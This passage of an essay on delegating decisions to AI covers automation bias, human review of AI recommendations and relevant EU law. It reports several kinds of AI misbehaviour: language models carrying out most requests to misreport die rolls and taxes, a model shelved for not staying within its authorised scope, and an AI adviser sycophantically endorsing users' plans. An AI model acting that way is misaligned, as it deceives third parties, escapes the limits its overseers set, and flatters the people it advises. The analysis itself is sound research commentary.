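| Prison sentence | Only the part not yet served | Liberty | No | Yes, but perhaps from prison |
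| Order to kill | No | Life | Only in general terms | No |

Agreement on the objective matters most to the argument from competence, because without it "most accurate" has no settled meaning. Whether a decision can be reversed or appealed affects whether the responsible party can correct a mistake or only compensate for it. The weight of the argument from legitimacy depends on which rights are at stake. A more capable machine would strengthen the argument from competence, but its mistakes could still cause harm that can't be undone, such as a year of wrongful imprisonment.

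Software can issue a parking fine using a camera's record of how long a car stayed. Whether the car overstayed is a factual question, the council wrote the rule, and it can refund a fine issued by mistake. But a fine is coercive, so if meeting any one of the four criteria is enough, the decision belongs to the non-delegable core. That seems too strict, which suggests that coercion should count only above some level of seriousness. Engin and colleagues leave others to draw the boundary in particular fields.

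The driver still needs a person to appeal to, because she may have overstayed while helping an injured cyclist. The rule doesn't mention this, and deciding whether to excuse her takes judgement. Without a working appeal, even small demands for money can do serious harm. The Robodebt notices did such harm, even though each one was also reversible in principle.

A lender can state its objective precisely. If it earns €1,000 on a loan the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on one she doesn't, it profits on average only when the chance of repayment is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A machine may well estimate that chance better than a bank manager. But the threshold comes from the lender's interests. An applicant refused because her chance was 80 per cent would probably have repaid, and she may think that fair access to credit should also affect the decision.

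A lender's records can't fully show how accurately a machine decides who should get a loan, because the lender finds out which borrowers default but never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. A machine that wrongly refuses a whole group could therefore look very accurate.

The lender can answer for the machine as it does for its staff, and a private firm doesn't need a democratic mandate to refuse a loan. So it may reasonably delegate the decision if it gives the real reasons, corrects false information and takes responsibility for the approval threshold. Telling an applicant "the computer refused you" would hide the lender's responsibility. The case for delegation also weakens if all lenders use the same system, because an applicant it misjudges then has nowhere else to borrow.

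Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned this rating when he gave Loomis a prison sentence in the maximum range, although the tool's developer had said it was not designed for sentencing.

A machine might predict reoffending better than judges do. But judges may also want a sentence to punish, to deter others or to reform the offender, and people disagree about how much each aim should count. An accurate prediction of reoffending is therefore not enough to determine a good sentence, just as a reliable measure of pupils' progress didn't identify bad teachers. Sentencing also meets all four criteria for the non-delegable core.

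The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It barred courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required warnings about the tool's limitations. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids laundering, since the judge has to account for the sentence himself. They admit that a judge might be swayed by the score and then find other reasons for the same result. If so, the court's rule would hold the judge answerable without ensuring that he had really made the decision.

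**Autonomous weapons.** Sparrow (2007) concludes in *Killer Robots* that using autonomous weapons is unethical, a conclusion Matthias avoided drawing about machines in general. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, he thinks it would be unfair to blame its designers, the commanding officer or the machine. He allows that armies could insist on blaming the officer, but says she would then sometimes be held responsible for actions she had no control over (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

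*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that an officer could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of her position. Victims would then have someone to hold to account. Such an agreement works well for debts, which one person can guarantee for another, but guilt is harder to transfer. The agreement doesn't make an officer a war criminal if she took every reasonable precaution, and she is to blame even without it if she sent out a weapon she knew to be unreliable.

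*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The argument from competence could support that view. If a machine mistook far fewer civilians for fighters than soldiers do, refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths, and the need to have someone to blame would be hard to defend to the victims' families.

But besides identifying a fighter, an attacker must judge how many civilian deaths a military advantage could justify, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The person killed can't appeal, and nobody can reverse a mistaken killing. These are stronger reasons to leave the order to a human than the responsibility gap is, because they would remain even if an officer agreed to take all the blame.

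Objections to letting a machine decide when to fire don't apply equally to every weapon. A defence system that shoots down incoming rockets may have only seconds to act, it targets objects rather than people, and the people it protects agree on what it should do. An army can give such a system permission to fire on rockets without giving it permission to fire on the people who launched them.

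## What human supervision of AI decisions achieves

Many people would let AI recommend a decision as long as a person makes it. This keeps somebody answerable for the decision and gives the people it affects someone to appeal to. But the person can improve decisions only if she sometimes rejects a recommendation and is usually right when she does.

An article published in The National in November 2026 imagines how human supervision can fail. A caseworker who used to read every request in full now receives each one with an AI recommendation that applies the rules correctly. She can accept it in seconds, but to override it she has to question the reasoning and defend a different decision. Over time she reads the supporting notes less closely. Then a request arrives from someone who missed a deadline because he was in hospital. The system recommends refusal, as the policy requires, and she accepts,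 although she could have made an exception, because she no longer notices when a case needs one.

### Automation bias

The caseworker's habit resembles automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained this bias by how people divide their attention. A caseworker with a full inbox will probably pay less attention to files that a machine seems to have dealt with already.

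Wrong AI suggestions can make even specialists much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

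Supervision can also suffer when rejecting an AI's suggestion takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An office creates the same problem if its software lets staff accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification for rejecting it.

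People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the general public with people at the United States Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice only 9.0 per cent of the time, and the other only 3.9 per cent.

People also follow bad advice when they think it comes from a person. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had.

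*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure of automation bias that counts only cases where someone first judges correctly and then changes their answer to match wrong advice. By that measure, a researcher who scored the caseworker against the policy would find no error, because the policy required her to refuse and she did. She made a mistake only if the benefit is meant to help people who had a good reason for applying late. Experiments like the one with radiologists use tasks with known answers, so they show how often people miss a factual error. They are weaker evidence of how often people miss a case where the rule itself gives a bad result.

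### Whether people and AI decide better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision. The paper puts every result on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

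People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.19), though this could have been chance.

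The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
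|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust an AI system. If so, a human supervisor improves accuracy least on the tasks where AI is strongest, which are also the ones organisations are most tempted to hand over.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, which includes language models. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each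 stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the overall pattern more credible.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can only show that AI helped people, because they don't measure how well the AI would have done without them. So a hospital that finds its doctors are more accurate with AI hasn't shown that their supervision makes the AI's diagnoses more accurate. The hospital may still want a doctor to make the decision, for reasons of responsibility or legitimacy, but it should find out how much accuracy it loses as a result.

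### When overruling the system helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person makes an AI system's yes-or-no decisions more accurate. If she keeps the system's answer whenever she agrees with it, then

accuracy together = accuracy of AI alone + share of cases she rightly overrules − share she wrongly overrules

She therefore improves on the AI only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

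Human reviewers find it harder to improve on an AI's decisions as the AI gets better. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's mistakes but also overrules 10 per cent of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 150 mistakes and introduces 70, so accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent. If it is wrong in only 100 cases, the same reviewer, working with equal skill and attention, corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 90, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent.

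Campagner and colleagues examined seven sets of medical data. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often the doctors kept their own answer when the AI disagreed and how often they were right to keep it.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Kept own answer | Right to keep it |
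|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

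Doctors with AI did better than both doctors alone and AI alone in only the last three tasks. In the other four, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that the doctors kept their own answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements with the AI. The paper calls these four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it, but the doctors usually didn't defer to the AI. The problem seems to be that they kept too many wrong answers, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Encouraging these doctors to question the AI more often could have made the results worse.

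Reviewers need to know which recommendations to doubt. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that reasonably predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, the file of the applicant in hospital contains an unusual fact that the deadline rule does not cover. A caseworker helps much more by looking for facts like this than by repeating a calculation that the system does better.

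### The person who sets the goal

A supervisor also influences decisions before the system makes them, through her instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how the form of those instructions affects honesty. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60.

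In the first experiment, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had to instruct a machine to do it:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

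In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. The percentages are not perfectly comparable because turning a dial differs somewhat from reporting a false number, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

Participants who used explicit rules had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6" to cheat, while those who used the dial could choose profit without telling the machine how to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

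The health authority's instruction to get more villagers to use the clinics is vague in the same way. An official might never tell her staff to ignore the housebound, but she could get the same result by asking an agent for higher attendance, and she might not recognise the decision to ignore them as her own.

The researchers also compared human and machine agents. People wrote instructions in ordinary language for either the die rolls or a task in which they could under-report their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the request reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty. The models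 were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, an organisation that replaces staff with AI may lose the unplanned safeguard of employees who refuse to cheat.

An agent may also do things that nobody asked for. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Someone therefore has to specify what an agent may do as well as what it should achieve. The software must also enforce those limits, because a supervisor can't refuse an action that the agent never submits for approval.

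### Advice that adapts to the person

Someone can keep full control of a decision and still get little independent judgement from an AI adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant acting as an adviser, and some answered without any discussion. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

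The average gift was £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

Participants also found the AI more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with them. The chat records support this, since 87 per cent of AI advisers endorsed the participant's plan, compared with 47 per cent of human advisers. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the users' point of view.

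In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, by contrast, models gave advice that closely matched their own rankings of charities. The results may differ because those users asked which of two recipients to choose, while Maier's participants were deciding how much of their own money to give up and had stated a preference before the chat began.

An adviser that adapts to the user may suit a personal financial decision, but it is a poor check on an official who already favours the mobile clinics, because it may agree with her and make her more confident. She could reduce this risk by asking for a recommendation before revealing her own view, or by asking another system to argue for the screening.

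### Which roles people accept for AI

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied what people consider appropriate when a model acts for someone. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated 11 ways for one player to divide £10 with another. About half rated divisions made by a person, and the rest rated the same divisions made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought other people found acceptable.

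People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model. But they rated 8 of the 11 divisions lower when the model made them. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1. People seem to expect the same result from a model as from a person, but to be less comfortable with the model making the decision.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US considered a game where the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They thought it was no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer than for a person to. They also thought it was more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, though the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money.

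*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between setting moral rules and checking that a company follows them. In its first four experiments, participants generally responded more favourably to a company when an AI, rather than an executive, did the checking. For a bank, for example, the average rating was 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. Participants thought the AI had fewer ulterior motives.

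But these experiments gave participants a reason to distrust the executive by mentioning financial incentives to break the rules. In the fifth experiment, 302 people in the US compared an AI with a named person on a scale from 0 (strongly favouring the person) to 100 (strongly favouring the AI). The average was 46.9 for checking rules, close to the midpoint, and 34.5 for setting them. This is good evidence that people object less to an AI checking rules than setting them, but not that they prefer an AI to a person for checking.

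All these results measure people's opinions, not how well AI checks decisions. They suggest that people might accept an arrangement in which a person decides and an AI checks the decision. This arrangement could help applicants whom a caseworker wrongly refused under the rules. But it wouldn't help the man in hospital unless someone had also told the AI to look for reasons to make an exception.

### What the law requires of the person

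Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

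A decision can count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a human signs it off, according to guidance that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A refusal may therefore still fall under Article 22 if the caseworker accepts every recommendation without reading the file.

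Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

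These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, so a person must take part in each one. How much this protects workers will depend on what counts as taking part. If a manager could comply by approving a list of names without looking into any of them, the same workers would lose their jobs as without the ban.

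The GDPR protects people against decisions with no real human involvement, while the AI Act is meant to ensure that a human can intervene effectively. Neither law can guarantee that a reviewer will overrule the right decisions. For example, a doctor with full authority to reject an AI's diagnoses may reject correct ones.

### When review changes the outcome

A reviewer needs enough time to find the cases that matter. A caseworker with 300 requests to review in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If she can identify 30 that need a full reading, she can spend ten minutes on each of those and about 27 seconds on each of the rest. The office could help by asking late applicants why they were late and sending her every request that gives a reason. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed, and the effect may depend on the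 task. However much time she has, she can't take an applicant's hospital stay into account unless she has read about it.

The caseworker also needs information that helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones. The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In a 2026 analysis, they linked explanations to larger improvements over people working alone, but didn't establish that the explanations caused them. Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make people defer more, and would rather tell reviewers how reliable the system is in each case. The caseworker would learn more from a note that the system doesn't consider why an application is late than from a well-written justification of the refusal.

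A reviewer must also have the power to refuse a recommendation, in practice as well as formally. None of these experiments varied that power, but without it a reviewer can't change the outcome. A caseworker may have the formal authority to override a recommendation but avoid using it if her manager measures her speed and questions every exception. The article in The National recommends rewarding staff who question recommendations, requiring active confirmation at key points, rotating people between roles, and naming a person responsible for the outcome of each of the most important decisions.

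Counting overrides is not enough to show whether review works. If a caseworker never overrides the system, its recommendations may all be good, or she may have stopped reading them. The office could find out by adding invented requests with known problems, as Dratsch's team added wrong suggestions to the mammograms. It could also ask a second person to decide a sample of real requests without seeing the recommendations, and examine the cases where the two decisions differ.

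Finally, the reviewer needs to know what the decision is meant to achieve. If the caseworker knows only the deadline, refusing the man in hospital looks correct. If she also knows that the deadline exists to help the office plan its budget and that the benefit is for people in difficulty, she has a reason to make an exception.

Similarly, the official who reviews the agent's campaign for the mobile clinics may have plenty of time, accurate attendance figures and the power to cancel any payment. She could still approve a bad plan if nobody has told her that the clinics are meant to reach people who can't easily travel.
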